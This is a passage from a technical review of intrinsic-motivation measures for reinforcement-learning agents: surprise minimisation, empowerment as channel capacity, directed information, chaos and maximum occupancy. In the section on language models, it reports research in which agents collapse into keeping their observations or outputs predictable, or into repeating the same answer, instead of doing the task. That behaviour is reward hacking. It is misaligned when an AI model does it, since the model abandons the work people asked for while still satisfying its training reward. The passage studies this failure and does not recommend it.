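In a maze where nothing moves, lowering entropy is useless, and an agent has to explore to find the exit. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let their agent, S-Adapt, find out whether raising or lowering entropy suits its environment. S-Adapt treats the two objectives like slot machines with unknown payouts, a problem known as a multi-armed bandit. It picks one objective for each episode and then scores the choice by

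f = |H(agent) − H(random)| / |H(random)|,

where H(agent) is the entropy of the states visited in that episode and H(random) is the average for an agent that acts at random. S-Adapt favours the objective with the higher average score, plus a bonus for whichever it has tried less often.

The earlier entropies for Tetris and Berzerk illustrate the choice. In Tetris, the SMiRL agent's entropy differed from the random player's by 70% and the novelty-seeking agent's by 9%, so the choice is to lower entropy. In Berzerk, the differences were 2% and 10%, so the choice is to raise it.

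Hugessen and colleagues compared S-Adapt with agents that always raised or always lowered entropy, with a random agent, and with agents trained on the task itself. Their test worlds included Butterflies, in which the agent catches insects that move at random, so each catch removes a source of unpredictability. The tests also included simplified versions of five Atari games.

| Environment | Entropies | S-Adapt's choice | What happened |
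|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Raising agent far above random, lowering agent slightly below | Raise | S-Adapt found the exit, while the lowering agent stood still |
| Tetris | S-Adapt about as low as the lowering agent | Lower | S-Adapt survived to the 200-step limit |
| Butterflies, 10×10 grid | Raising and lowering agents about equally far from random | Raise | S-Adapt avoided the butterflies |
| Butterflies, 32×32 grid | Lowering agent much further from random | Lower | S-Adapt caught more than half |
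| Simplified Space Invaders, Seaquest and Asterix | Task-trained agent about level with random | The direction with the larger change | Entropy was a poor guide to the game score |

In Butterflies, S-Adapt's choice depends on how many butterflies the random agent catches. On a crowded grid, the random agent catches most of them by accident, which leaves little entropy to remove, so S-Adapt learns to avoid them. On a nearly empty grid, the random agent catches few, so S-Adapt learns to catch almost all of them. Hugessen and colleagues call this choosing the more controllable direction, but an agent that can catch butterflies can do so on either grid.

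In the full version of the Atari game Freeway, the agent that always lowered entropy scored zero. S-Adapt did slightly better than the agent that always raised entropy, but worse than the agent trained on the task.

Furutanpey and Dustdar avoid switching between objectives by rewarding what an agent can learn. Their ideal reward is the information an action provides about how the world works, minus a penalty for unpredictability that would remain even if the agent already knew this. The reward encourages the agent to explore while it is still learning and to avoid noise afterwards. In their own 10×10 maze, a practical version of the reward led the agent to the exit in 79% of episodes during its best stretch of training, compared with 1% for SMiRL. But the rate fell to 4% by the end of training, because an agent that has learned the maze has no more reason to visit the exit than any other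 quiet spot. A simpler novelty-seeking method, with no penalty for noise, reached 100% at its best and also beat SMiRL at catching butterflies, so these two tests don't show that an agent needs both parts of the reward.

### What a comparison with a random agent rules out

Hugessen and colleagues argue that a random agent can't respond to what it observes, so an agent whose entropy is very different must be exerting control. The comparison does rule out narrowing or widening that would happen whatever the agent did, which is why the drain and the noise source both score zero against random commands. (As a percentage, the drain's score is 0/0, so it's safer to use the plain difference.)

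The comparison can't show that an agent responds to its observations. An empty parked car's position is far more predictable than that of a car driven at random. Control without observations can also reduce entropy, as Touchette and Lloyd's theorem allows.

In Furutanpey and Dustdar's version of Butterflies, a random agent caught an average of 2.29 out of six butterflies and SMiRL caught 2.71. An agent that walked to the centre of the grid and stayed there, ignoring the butterflies, caught 2.45, which gave it more than a third of SMiRL's advantage over random play. The right baseline for testing whether an agent uses what it sees is therefore the best policy that ignores the butterflies, which is more demanding than random movement.

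A more direct check is the mutual information between an agent's situation and its action, which is zero for a random agent. In the maze, Furutanpey and Dustdar's agent scored 0.81 bits over the last fifth of training, so it was clearly responding to its position, even though it hardly ever reached the exit by the end.

A measure based on the difference in entropy between an agent and a random one can also miss skill. In the simplified Space Invaders, the task-trained agent had about the same entropy as the random agent, because playing well doesn't make the game more or less predictable.

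Even when the difference in entropy is large and depends on feedback, it describes only one policy. A Tetris agent that keeps the board nearly empty might be unable to do anything else. Berseth and colleagues' checkerboard is better evidence of power, because they obtained a different arrangement by changing the agent's starting record. They showed only two patterns, a checkerboard and a box. Testing more targets would begin to distinguish an agent that can bring about many different outcomes from one that always pushes toward the same outcome.

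### Predictable language models

Language-model agents have also learned to keep their observations predictable instead of completing their tasks. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The agents earned 10 points for completing a task and an extra reward, totaling at most 0.1 points per attempt, when their predictions of the next observation improved. Yet all eleven runs that kept this extra reward with the standard training method collapsed. A model with four billion parameters completed 34% of its test tasks after 25 training steps. After 85 steps, it completed none, and it used up all fifty moves while predicting its observations perfectly.

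Such a small reward could dominate because the training method, GRPO, scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt fails, most of the differences between them come from the prediction reward. In a simplified case, four failed attempts earn prediction rewards of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Their scores are then −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and would be the same if the prediction rewards were ten times smaller. Wang tried a tenfold reduction, and the agents still collapsed.

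Without the division, agents completed 53% of tasks in the final test. Agents trained the same way but without any prediction reward completed 58%, so the reward had no measurable benefit even when it was safe. Wang also tried a random reward that had the same variance but that the agents could not influence. It cut success to 23% but didn't cause a complete collapse, which suggests that the complete collapse was partly due to the agents' ability to make their own observations predictable. Most of these comparisons rest on single runs, and all use one family of models.

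Other researchers have rewarded language models for making their own output predictable, a narrower target than the state of the world, and the failure is similar. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), one run's output entropy fell almost to zero while its accuracy on programming problems dropped from 15.8% to 8.3%. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) reports that a model trained to minimize the entropy of its output soon produced the same character whatever the prompt, which satisfied the reward as specified.

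Rewarding a model for agreement among its own answers can have the same effect. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) trained a small model this way on 64 multiple-choice questions, and the model ended up giving the same letter for most of them. A large enough bonus for varied answers prevented this collapse. Every run collapsed when the bonus was 0.8 times the predicted threshold, and none did when it was about 1.2 times.

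## Empowerment: the capacity of the channel from actions to outcomes

Empowerment compares what would follow from different actions, so unlike a score computed from one policy's outcomes, it can show whether the agent could have brought about a different outcome. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced it in 2005 in two papers, *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* and *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*.

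Klyubin and colleagues wanted a single quantity that could guide any animal or robot, whatever its body or task. A bacterium does better with more sugar around it, a chimpanzee with higher status and a person with more money, partly because these give them more options. Players of the board game Othello similarly try to increase their "mobility", the number of moves open to them. But the number of available actions is a poor measure of control, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions. The researchers therefore turned to information theory.

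In that theory, a sender transmits a signal and a receiver gets a version of it that may contain errors. The channel is the set of probabilities that link what the sender transmits to what arrives. Its capacity is the largest mutual information between the two that the sender could create by choosing how often to use each signal. For empowerment, the signal is the agent's sequence of actions A over a fixed number of steps, and what arrives is the reading S of the agent's sensors afterwards:

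empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A;S).

The maximum is over all probability distributions p(a) on action sequences. The agent's body and surroundings fix p(s|a), the probability that action sequence a leads to reading s. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same reading has zero empowerment. An agent that can reliably bring about either of two readings has 1 bit.

### Variety across actions, concentration within each

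The mutual information between actions and outcomes is the uncertainty about the outcome minus the average uncertainty that remains once the action is known:

I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A).

*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) describes empowerment as a combination of variety and controllability. An agent has high empowerment when many outcomes are possible and each action leads to a predictable one.

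Concentration enters through the second term. Once the action is fixed, a narrower distribution of outcomes raises the score. But the score falls again if the outcomes stay just as narrow when the actions vary. Adding and subtracting the entropy H₀ of any default distribution makes the connection exact:

I(A;S) = [H₀ − H(S|A)] − [H₀ − H(S)].

The first bracket is the average concentration when the action is known. The second is the concentration that remains for an observer who doesn't know which action the agent chose. The default cancels, so calculating empowerment doesn't require imagining the world without the agent. It still requires listing the agent's possible actions, which may be no easier when the agent is an AI system with internet access.

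The difference between the brackets is zero for the drain, where both are 3 bits, and for the noise source, where both are zero. For the steerer it is 3 bits, because each command concentrates the outcomes by 3 bits, but an observer who doesn't know the command can't narrow them down at all.

| System | H(S), command unknown (bits) | H(S given A), command known (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
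| Steerer | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Drain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise source | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Machine with one reliable button | 2.07 | 1.35 | 0.72 |

Concentration against random commands gave the three test systems the same scores as empowerment does, but it gave 2.93 bits to the machine in the last row, which has one button for outcome 0 and seven that produce outcomes at random. Empowerment is the first measure here that gives low scores to the drain and the noise source without overrating that machine.

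The figure of 0.72 bits describes repeated use. If the operator and someone watching the outcomes have agreed on a code, the operator can send messages over many presses at close to 0.72 bits per press with almost no errors. A single press can't achieve this reliably. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) implies this when it notes that any capacity describes coding over repeated uses.

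### Finding the maximum

If no chance is involved, the maximum needs no search. The agent should make all the outcomes it can reach equally likely, so its empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. With chance, the usual method is an algorithm that Blahut and Arimoto published in 1972:

1. Start with any probabilities for the actions, usually equal ones. None may be zero, because the algorithm can't raise a probability from zero.
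2. For each action a, calculate d(a), the KL divergence of the outcomes that follow a from the overall mixture of outcomes. An action with a large d(a) leaves a distinctive trace.
3. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the average of d(a), which is the mutual information, stops rising.

The machine with one reliable button is simple enough to work through by hand. Its seven random buttons have identical effects, so they can count as one action.

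| Round | Probability of the reliable button | d, reliable button | d, random button | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.830 | 0.604 | 0.717 |
| 2 | 0.539 | 0.745 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.727 | 0.717 | 0.723 |
| Limit | 0.550 | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.723 |

In the first round, outcome 0 has a probability of 9/16 in the mixture, so d for the reliable button is log₂(16/9), or 0.830 bits. The random button has a lower d, so the algorithm shifts probability to the reliable one. Outcome 0 then becomes more common and less informative, which lowers the reliable button's d until the two values converge. The capacity always lies between the average d and the largest d, so the gap between them bounds the remaining error.

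Each round is simple, but the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon, the number of steps the agent may take. An agent on an open grid that can move in four directions or stay put has 3,125 sequences of five actions, nearly ten million of ten and about 95 trillion of twenty, but it can reach only 61 cells in five steps and 841 in twenty. Without noise, a program can track the cells and ignore the routes to them. Noise can give each sequence its own distribution of outcomes, and the algorithm then has to compare them all.

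*Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the algorithm as too slow for a robot to run while moving and proposes a faster substitute. Salge and colleagues describe another shortcut, "impoverished empowerment", which keeps only the few short action sequences that contribute most to the capacity, then extends those from where they end. For large systems, *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) recommends reporting a lower bound on the capacity and the settings used to estimate it.

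A short horizon takes little computation but can mislead. Over one step, an agent with walls just beyond the neighbouring cells scores as high as one in an open field. A long horizon can give every position the same score. Salge and colleagues give the example of a maze with a hundred cells and a horizon of a hundred steps, where the agent can reach every cell from every other and so has 6.64 bits wherever it starts. The score is then useless for deciding where to stand, but it is correct, because the starting position no longer limits what the agent can reach.

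### Capacity and what the agent does with it

The steerer's capacity is 3 bits whatever its operator does, but the mutual information between commands and outcomes depends on which buttons the operator presses and how often. It is zero if the operator always presses the same button, 1 bit if the operator uses two buttons equally often, and 3 bits only if the operator uses all eight equally often.

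The dictator who always gives the same orders therefore gets full credit for the other orders the army would have carried out, despite scoring zero against swapped responses.

However, an operator who chooses buttons by rolling an eight-sided die realizes the most information, so realized information doesn't show whether someone is acting with a purpose. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge* therefore uses the maximizing choice of actions only to score a state, not to predict behaviour. An agent that seeks empowerment would move to places from which it could bring about many different outcomes, rather than choose its actions at random. It wouldn't necessarily bring about any of those outcomes.

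Capacity is also a poor measure of competence. Takahashi and Hayashi interpret empowerment as a property of a body and its environment, and warn against using it to score a particular controller. If two AI models operate identical robots, the robots have the same capacity even if one model is incompetent. To distinguish between the models, we would have to take the maximum over only the policies that each could carry out. The definition in Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, allows this because it takes the maximum over a stated set of agents. Limits on memory or computing power shrink the set, which can lower the score but never raise it. Working out which policies a model could carry out is much harder than listing its motors or software tools.

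### Actions that respond to observations

Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for agents that choose a whole sequence of actions in advance. Most agents can adjust to what they observe, which can increase their control. Suppose a signal shows red or green at random, and four buttons affect a lamp. On red, buttons 1 and 2 turn the lamp on and off, while buttons 3 and 4 leave it on or off at random. On green, the pairs swap roles. An agent that must choose a button before seeing the signal will pick from the working pair half the time at best, which gives a capacity of 0.5 bits. An agent that sees the signal first has a capacity of 1 bit.

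Feedback also creates a trap for the calculation. Suppose that nature tosses a coin and an agent then copies the result into its next action. The mutual information between the agent's actions and its observations is 1 bit, but the influence runs from the coin to the agent. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, avoided this trap with directed information, which the information theorist James Massey had introduced in 1990. For actions A and observations O over n steps, with each action just before the observation of the same number, it is

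I(A→O) = Σ I(A₁,…,Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁,…,Oᵢ₋₁), summed over i from 1 to n.

At each step, this sum counts only the information that the actions so far give about the *current* observation beyond what earlier observations gave. The copied coin adds nothing, because the copy comes after the toss and has no effect on later tosses. Closed-loop empowerment is the maximum of this sum over all policies, including those that respond to observations.

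This version can't score lower than the original because, as *Goal Revelation as a Bridge* explains, its policies include action sequences chosen in advance, and the history includes the last observation. Salge and colleagues expected the difference to be small in most settings and the extra computation to be considerable, but feedback doubles the score in the lamp example.

### The mirror image of empowerment

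Directed information can also be measured the other way, from observations to actions. Abel and colleagues call this plasticity, the extent to which an agent's observations influence its actions. An agent that always acts the same way or acts at random has no plasticity. In their framework, the agent and the environment each receive and send signals, so their roles can be swapped. The agent's influence on the environment is therefore the environment's plasticity, and vice versa.

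For a given agent and environment, the two directed informations add up to the ordinary mutual information between actions and observations. If the period starts partway through a history, the calculation must condition on the earlier events. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, so neither can the sum. With eight possible commands and eight possible outcomes, the limit over ten rounds is 30 bits. An operator who sends random commands to the steerer has 30 bits of influence and no plasticity. One who sends the noise source a fixed first command, then repeats each outcome as the next command, has 27 bits of plasticity and no influence.

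Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the first room, the lever does nothing and a coin toss sets the light. The lever's influence gradually increases along the row until, in the last room, it controls the light completely. The mouse can learn the most about the coin in the first room and has the most control over the light in the last.

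They conclude that designers must balance the two qualities. But the limit applies to what one agent actually does over one period, not to its capacity. The steerer's operator could respond to every piece of news and still have 3 bits of empowerment. Giving up plasticity also doesn't automatically bring influence, since an operator who always sends the same command realizes neither. The agent can also alternate between periods of learning and acting.

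Abel and colleagues also speculate that something is an agent if and only if it has some of both. This would exclude a die that sends commands to the steerer, even though the die achieves the steerer's full capacity.

### A finer sensor gives a higher score

Without a default, the measure still depends on how we choose to coarse-grain outcomes. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The same page ends up open either way, but the reader feels something different.

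Klyubin and colleagues measured the effect in a grid containing a box that the agent could push. When the agent's sensor reported only its own position, its empowerment over five steps was 5.93 bits everywhere, because it could reach 61 cells. When the sensor also reported the box's position, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the agent could reach about 221 combinations of its own position and the box's. The agent could push the box just as far in both cases. If the box was too heavy to move, sensing it made no difference to empowerment.

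The choice of sensor can even give the drain a high score. Suppose its control panel plays a different note for each command, and the description of the outcome includes the note. The drain then has 3 bits of empowerment, as does the noise source. Salge and colleagues describe the extreme case of a sensor that records every action the agent has taken. On the grid, that sensor would give any agent 11.6 bits over five steps, even one locked in a cell.

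When quantities are continuous, the capacity may have no upper limit. If a dial sets a room's temperature exactly, and a thermometer can distinguish sixteen readings across the dial's range, the dial provides 4 bits. A thermometer ten times as fine raises this to 7.3 bits, and every further tenfold improvement adds 3.3. Real sensors are noisy, so *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds noise to its simulated ones to keep the capacity finite. Takahashi and Hayashi require anyone comparing systems to report the coarse-graining or noise and to hold it fixed. Otherwise, upgrading a robot's camera could look like an increase in the robot's strength.

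Empowerment also depends on whose sensor records the outcomes. Klyubin and colleagues chose the agent's own, because an animal can't be guided by effects it never perceives. But by this measure, a missile operator who never learns where the missiles land has zero empowerment. To measure power, an inspector should describe outcomes in the same terms for every system, whether or not the system can observe them.

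### Many trivial choices against one important one

Suppose one person controls twenty light switches and another controls a single button that launches a missile. The first has 20 bits of empowerment and the second has 1, but most people would say the second is more powerful. Capacity depends on how many outcomes an agent can tell apart and reliably produce, not on how much those outcomes matter.

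Klyubin and colleagues acknowledged this. They imagined an animal that lives in complete darkness but can produce a flash visible to its own eyes. Evolution guided by empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, even if the flash were useless. The researchers presented independence from the "meaning" of actions and states as the main advantage of using information theory, because it lets the same measure apply to any task.

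One defence of empowerment is that it is meant for agents that don't yet know what they will need. Salge and colleagues compare it to owning a corkscrew, which most people would rather have than not, even with no bottle to open. Treating all options alike is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about their importance, but less so for someone who knows what the missile can do.

Another reply is to choose a sensor that records only what matters. *Multi-Agent Empowerment* includes this choice in its definition, on the grounds that an agent need not care about its entire future state. If the inspector records only whether a city is still standing, the light switches score zero and the button scores 1 bit. That ranking is right, but the score now depends on the inspector's judgment of what matters, a dependence the original measure was designed to avoid.

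Noise blurs outcomes that are close together, so actions with widely different effects contribute more to empowerment. Salge and colleagues note that a little noise helps impoverished empowerment to select action sequences that end far apart. But physical distance is a poor guide to importance. Signing a treaty can matter far more than scattering a bucket of sand across a beach, though it moves only a few milligrams of ink.

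A longer horizon helps in some cases, because important choices often affect what an agent can do afterwards. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating all the actions of a dead animal as having the same effect, so that its empowerment falls to zero. An animal that tries to preserve its future empowerment will then avoid predators. Preserving empowerment is therefore a reason to avoid disasters, but an agent's empowerment barely rises when it gains the ability to cause one. If the person with twenty switches also had a button that destroyed the whole panel, the button would add one possible outcome to the existing 1,048,576. That would increase the person's empowerment by about a millionth of a bit, although pressing the button would permanently remove the other 20 bits.

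## Empowerment in unstable and chaotic systems

Instability should give a weak agent a lot of empowerment, which is the capacity of the channel from its actions to later states. For example, a light touch can decide which way a broom balanced on a palm will fall, but it barely moves a broom hanging from a hook. However, a draught can also decide which way the balanced broom falls, so instability amplifies random disturbances as well as the agent's actions.

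### A formula for weak actions

Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, worked out how empowerment depends on instability. They assume that the agent's actions are weak. The machine it controls then mostly follows the course it would have taken anyway, and each push shifts the later states by an amount proportional to the push. If Δa lists the pushes and Δx the resulting shifts, then

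Δx = F Δa + noise.

Each entry of the sensitivity matrix F is the shift in one later measurement per unit of one earlier push. It equals the push's immediate effect multiplied by the factor by which the machine stretches or shrinks small differences at each later step. If the immediate effect is 1 and differences double at every step, the entries for that push are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

When the pushes and the noise follow normal distributions, this is a linear Gaussian channel, and information theory supplies its capacity. If the noise has variance 1 in every direction,

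capacity = max of ½ Σ log₂(1 + sᵢ² Pᵢ).

The sᵢ are the singular values of F, the factors by which F amplifies pushes along a set of independent directions. Pᵢ is the power, or variance, of the agent's pushes in direction i, and the maximum is over all ways of dividing a fixed total power among the directions. Without a limit on the total, the agent could force any outcome and the capacity would be infinite. Tiomkin and colleagues print the singular values without the square, but the square belongs there, as in the equivalent formula in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, because tripling a push multiplies its variance by nine.

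Suppose a system makes pushes four times as large in one direction and leaves them unchanged in another. With a total power of 0.5, the agent does best by putting all of it into the stronger direction, which gives 1.58 bits. With a total power of 3, it does best by putting 1.97 into the stronger direction and 1.03 into the weaker, which gives 3.02 bits. Engineers call this "water-filling" because the power fills the best direction to a certain level before any spills into the next.

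The formula allows any schedule of acting and observing. For ordinary empowerment, the agent keeps acting until a single final observation. If it instead pushes once and waits a very long time, its capacity depends mainly on how fast the effect of the push grows. Physicists call the average growth rate of small differences a Lyapunov exponent, and a positive one is the usual sign of chaos. For repeated doubling, the exponent is 1 bit per step. An ordinary Lyapunov exponent allows initial differences in any direction, but a driver, for example, can't push a car sideways. Tiomkin and colleagues therefore define "control Lyapunov exponents", which cover only differences that the agent's own actions can produce. Once the amplification s is large, the capacity for one push is close to log₂ s + ½ log₂ P. It therefore grows by the exponent at every step, so chaos raises empowerment under this formula.

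Tiomkin and colleagues tested the formula on pendulums, without any reward for balancing them. At each moment, the controller chose the torque leading to the state with the highest empowerment over the next half second. Because the motor was weak, the controller pushed the hanging pendulum back and forth at full torque to build up energy. After about 13 seconds the pendulum reached the top, where very small torques kept it upright. A controller that used control Lyapunov exponents took about 10 seconds, as did one that considered the effect of a single push on the whole path that followed. With ordinary empowerment, the controller also balanced a pole on a moving cart and a double pendulum, which can move chaotically, even though the latter had a motor only at the joint between its two links.

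A small push makes the most difference when the pendulum is at the top, but the controller kept it almost still once it got there. The controller's empowerment was high because it could have sent the pendulum either way. Concentration would also have been high because the pendulum's position was predictable. But the controller already had the equations of motion, so these experiments don't show that an agent could find such states while still learning how the system it controls works.

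### Where the noise enters

Take a number x that doubles at every step:

x′ = 2x + action + noise.

The agent pushes once, in the first step, and its push has variance 1. Somebody reads x after eleven steps. By then, ten doublings have multiplied the push by 1,024 and its variance by 2²⁰. If the only noise is an error of variance 1 in the final reading, the capacity is

½ log₂(1 + 2²⁰) = 10.0 bits,

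and every further step adds another bit.

Now suppose that the reading is perfect, but a random disturbance of variance 1 enters at every step. The disturbance in the first step doubles ten times, just as the push does, the next one doubles nine times, and so on. Their variances add up to 1,398,101, against 1,048,576 for the push, so the capacity is only

½ log₂(1 + 0.75) = 0.40 bits.

| Steps | Doubling, noise in the reading only | Doubling, noise at every step | No doubling, noise at every step |
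|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 2.04 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 11 | 10.00 | 0.40 | 0.06 |

Doubling makes a small push easier to detect, but it can't remove noise already mixed with the push, because it amplifies both. It still helps a little when noise enters at every step, because the early push outgrows later disturbances that would otherwise gradually obscure it.

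Most real systems have both noise in the final reading and disturbances at each step. If the reading has an error of variance 1 and the disturbances at each step are a thousandth the size of the push, the capacity grows by about a bit per step at first and then levels off near 9.8 bits. How much power chaos gives an agent therefore depends on how large the disturbances are and when they enter. Tiomkin and colleagues point out that the system amplifies disturbances in the same way as the agent's actions, and they include noise in the final reading to compare different states. If disturbances along the way were the main source of noise, the top of the pendulum's swing should lose much of its advantage.

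Not knowing the starting point has a similar effect. If x starts at an unknown value with variance 1, and the only other noise is in the reading, the capacity after eleven steps is 0.16 bits, because the doublings amplify the unknown starting value along with the push.

### Knowing the offset

The number of doublings can grow without limit, but a chaotic system such as the amplifier stays within bounds. The amplifier has only eight outcomes, so its capacity can't exceed 3 bits however many doublings there are. The capacity is 3 bits if the operator knows the hidden offset and zero otherwise.

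Chen and Prokopenko (2024) distinguish the two calculations in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*. Their general, or context-free, empowerment averages the effects of each action over the possible states of the world and then finds the capacity, which gives zero for the amplifier. Their average context-dependent empowerment finds the capacity for each state of the world and then takes the average, which gives 3 bits. An inspector who uses the context-dependent version assumes that the agent knows which state the world is in.

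In a chaotic system, knowledge of the starting state is useful for only a short time. An operator who has measured the amplifier's starting number to 23 binary digits, or about one part in eight million, has 3 bits of empowerment over the outcome after 20 doublings. Each further doubling uses up one known digit, so empowerment falls by one bit each time and reaches zero after 23 doublings. To control the outcome one doubling further ahead, the operator must measure the starting number twice as precisely. Two operators with the same controls can therefore differ greatly in power if one has better instruments.

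*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) defines empowerment so that it depends on what the agent can see and on its beliefs about what it can't see. This definition correctly assigns zero empowerment to an operator who considers all eight offsets equally likely.

But an operator who is certain that the offset is 6, when all eight values are equally likely, would calculate 3 bits from this belief but get the intended outcome only one time in eight. To measure such an agent's power, an inspector has to work out how much its observations reveal about the offset and ignore its confidence.

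The choice of calculation also affects whether an agent that maximizes empowerment will look for information. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, imagine a machine with an alarm that may ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. When the machine starts, the agent chooses permanently between finding out whether the alarm will ever ring and having a display that responds to its buttons. Its empowerment is 1 bit when it can change the display and zero when the display is off, so an agent that maximizes empowerment always chooses the display. This choice seems right for a measure of power, since the agent can't affect the alarm. The same choice would be wrong if it meant giving up the chance to read the amplifier's offset. The context-dependent calculation would lead to this mistake, because it gives 3 bits whether or not the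 agent has read the offset.

A system can also be very sensitive as a whole without giving its parts the most empowerment. Chen and Prokopenko simulated a 50×50 grid of tiny magnets that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. They treated each magnet as an agent that can flip or stay, and that senses only whether it agrees with its four neighbours. This choice gives it 1 bit of empowerment unless the neighbours are evenly split, because then it senses the same thing either way. Average empowerment was highest when the magnets influenced one another strongly and nearly all were aligned, not at the critical strength of influence, where a slight change in that strength reorganizes the whole grid.

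### Rewarding every possible future

Empowerment counts only the variety that an agent's actions can create. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed a force that pushes a physical system towards states with the most varied futures, whatever the source of the variety. For a present state x and a horizon τ, the causal path entropy is

S(x, τ) = −k Σ Pr(path | x) ln Pr(path | x),

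where the sum covers every path the system might take up to the horizon (for continuous motion it is an integral) and k is a constant that converts the result to physical units. The causal entropic force is

force = T × (the gradient of S at x),

where T sets the strength of the force. This is almost the reverse of concentration, since it moves the system to where its future is hardest to predict.

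In simulations, the force moved a particle to the middle of a box and made a cart swing up a hanging pole and balance it. In a tool-use puzzle, the force acted on a disc too large to enter a tube. The disc knocked a smaller disc into the tube, which released a third disc stuck inside. In another puzzle, two discs in separate compartments each pulled one end of a string, and together they brought an object within reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer compare these results to tests of intelligence in chimpanzees, crows and elephants.

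The variety in these futures comes from random thermal kicks. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain the pull towards the middle of the box by the paths available through "Brownian motion", the jitter of a small particle under molecular collisions. No agent chooses among those paths, just as a leaf in a gusty street has many possible futures but no control over which one happens. Path entropy corresponds to H(S) in the formula for mutual information but doesn't subtract H(S|A), so it can count passive diffusion as freedom of action. The single-push version of empowerment that Tiomkin and colleagues tested on the pendulum fixes this by counting only the variety that the agent's opening push can produce.

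Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that the force should often be zero. When time moves in discrete steps, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies added at each step. If the random kicks are equally strong everywhere, each step adds the same entropy. For example, someone who tosses a coin to decide each step along an endless road has 1,024 equally likely ten-step paths, or 10 bits of entropy, from any starting point. Path entropy therefore has no gradient, so there is no force.

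According to Kappen, the walls of the box don't change this, because a path that bounces off a wall is the mirror image of one that would have continued. Walls that absorbed the particle could create a force, but Wissner-Gross and Freer specify elastic collisions. In continuous time, the path entropy is infinite unless it is measured relative to some reference motion, which they don't specify. Kappen allows that the argument fails if the entropy leaves out some of the moving parts, which might explain the two puzzles but not the particle or the pole. The simulated pole did balance, but the objection implies that the stated formula doesn't explain why.

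Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, objected that a simpler model of an elastic body had produced the main equations a decade earlier. Canessa also called the claim that adaptive behaviour maximizes the diversity of future paths "only partially true". These objections are mostly about priority, and Kappen's is more serious for anyone who wants to use the measure.

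### Maximum occupancy

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, separate the variety an agent chooses from the variety that simply happens to it. Under their maximum occupancy principle, the reward at each step is

H(A|s) + β H(S′|s,a),

where H(A|s) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action in its present state and H(S′|s,a) is the uncertainty about the next state once it has acted. Later rewards count for somewhat less than earlier ones. A dead agent has only one action available and earns nothing more, so an agent that likes variety also has a reason to stay alive. In one simulation, a mouse that followed this principle lured a cat round an obstacle to reach some food, and it ran clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A mouse rewarded only for survival ran clockwise up to 90% of the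 time.

The weight β determines whether the agent values noise. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this with a pole on a cart whose motor sometimes failed in the right-hand half of the track. With β at zero, the agent avoided that half more as failures became more frequent. It spent more time there as β increased. In a world of four rooms, one of which moved the agent at random, a higher β also drew the agent to the random room. Agents that gave more weight to the future spent less time in that room because they couldn't reliably get back to their food.

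Mylonas and Moreno-Bote extended the maximum occupancy principle to agents that can't see everything, and set β to zero in their simulations. Their agent lived on a 5×5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners, and had to visit a source to tell whether it had food. It moved freely when well fed and headed for food when its energy fell to about half. They compared it with an active inference agent, which seeks preferred states and tries to reduce its uncertainty. When the two agents had similar lifespans, the maximum occupancy agent travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 times for the active inference agent.

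An agent that maximized empowerment stayed near one source. It planned only five steps ahead and the other source was eight steps away, so this result is weak evidence about empowerment itself. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote thought a ten-step horizon would take too much computation.

Kiefer argues that maximizing entropy produces goal-directed behaviour only under a constraint that keeps the agent in existence. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote reply that this constraint is already present, because an agent that dies loses all its future choices.

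Neither path entropy nor maximum occupancy works as a measure of power. The table gives the scores in bits for one step of each test system when the operator chooses all eight commands equally often.

| System | Variety of outcomes | Occupancy, β = 0 | Occupancy, β = 1 | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerer | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Drain | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Noise source | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Amplifier, offset hidden | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
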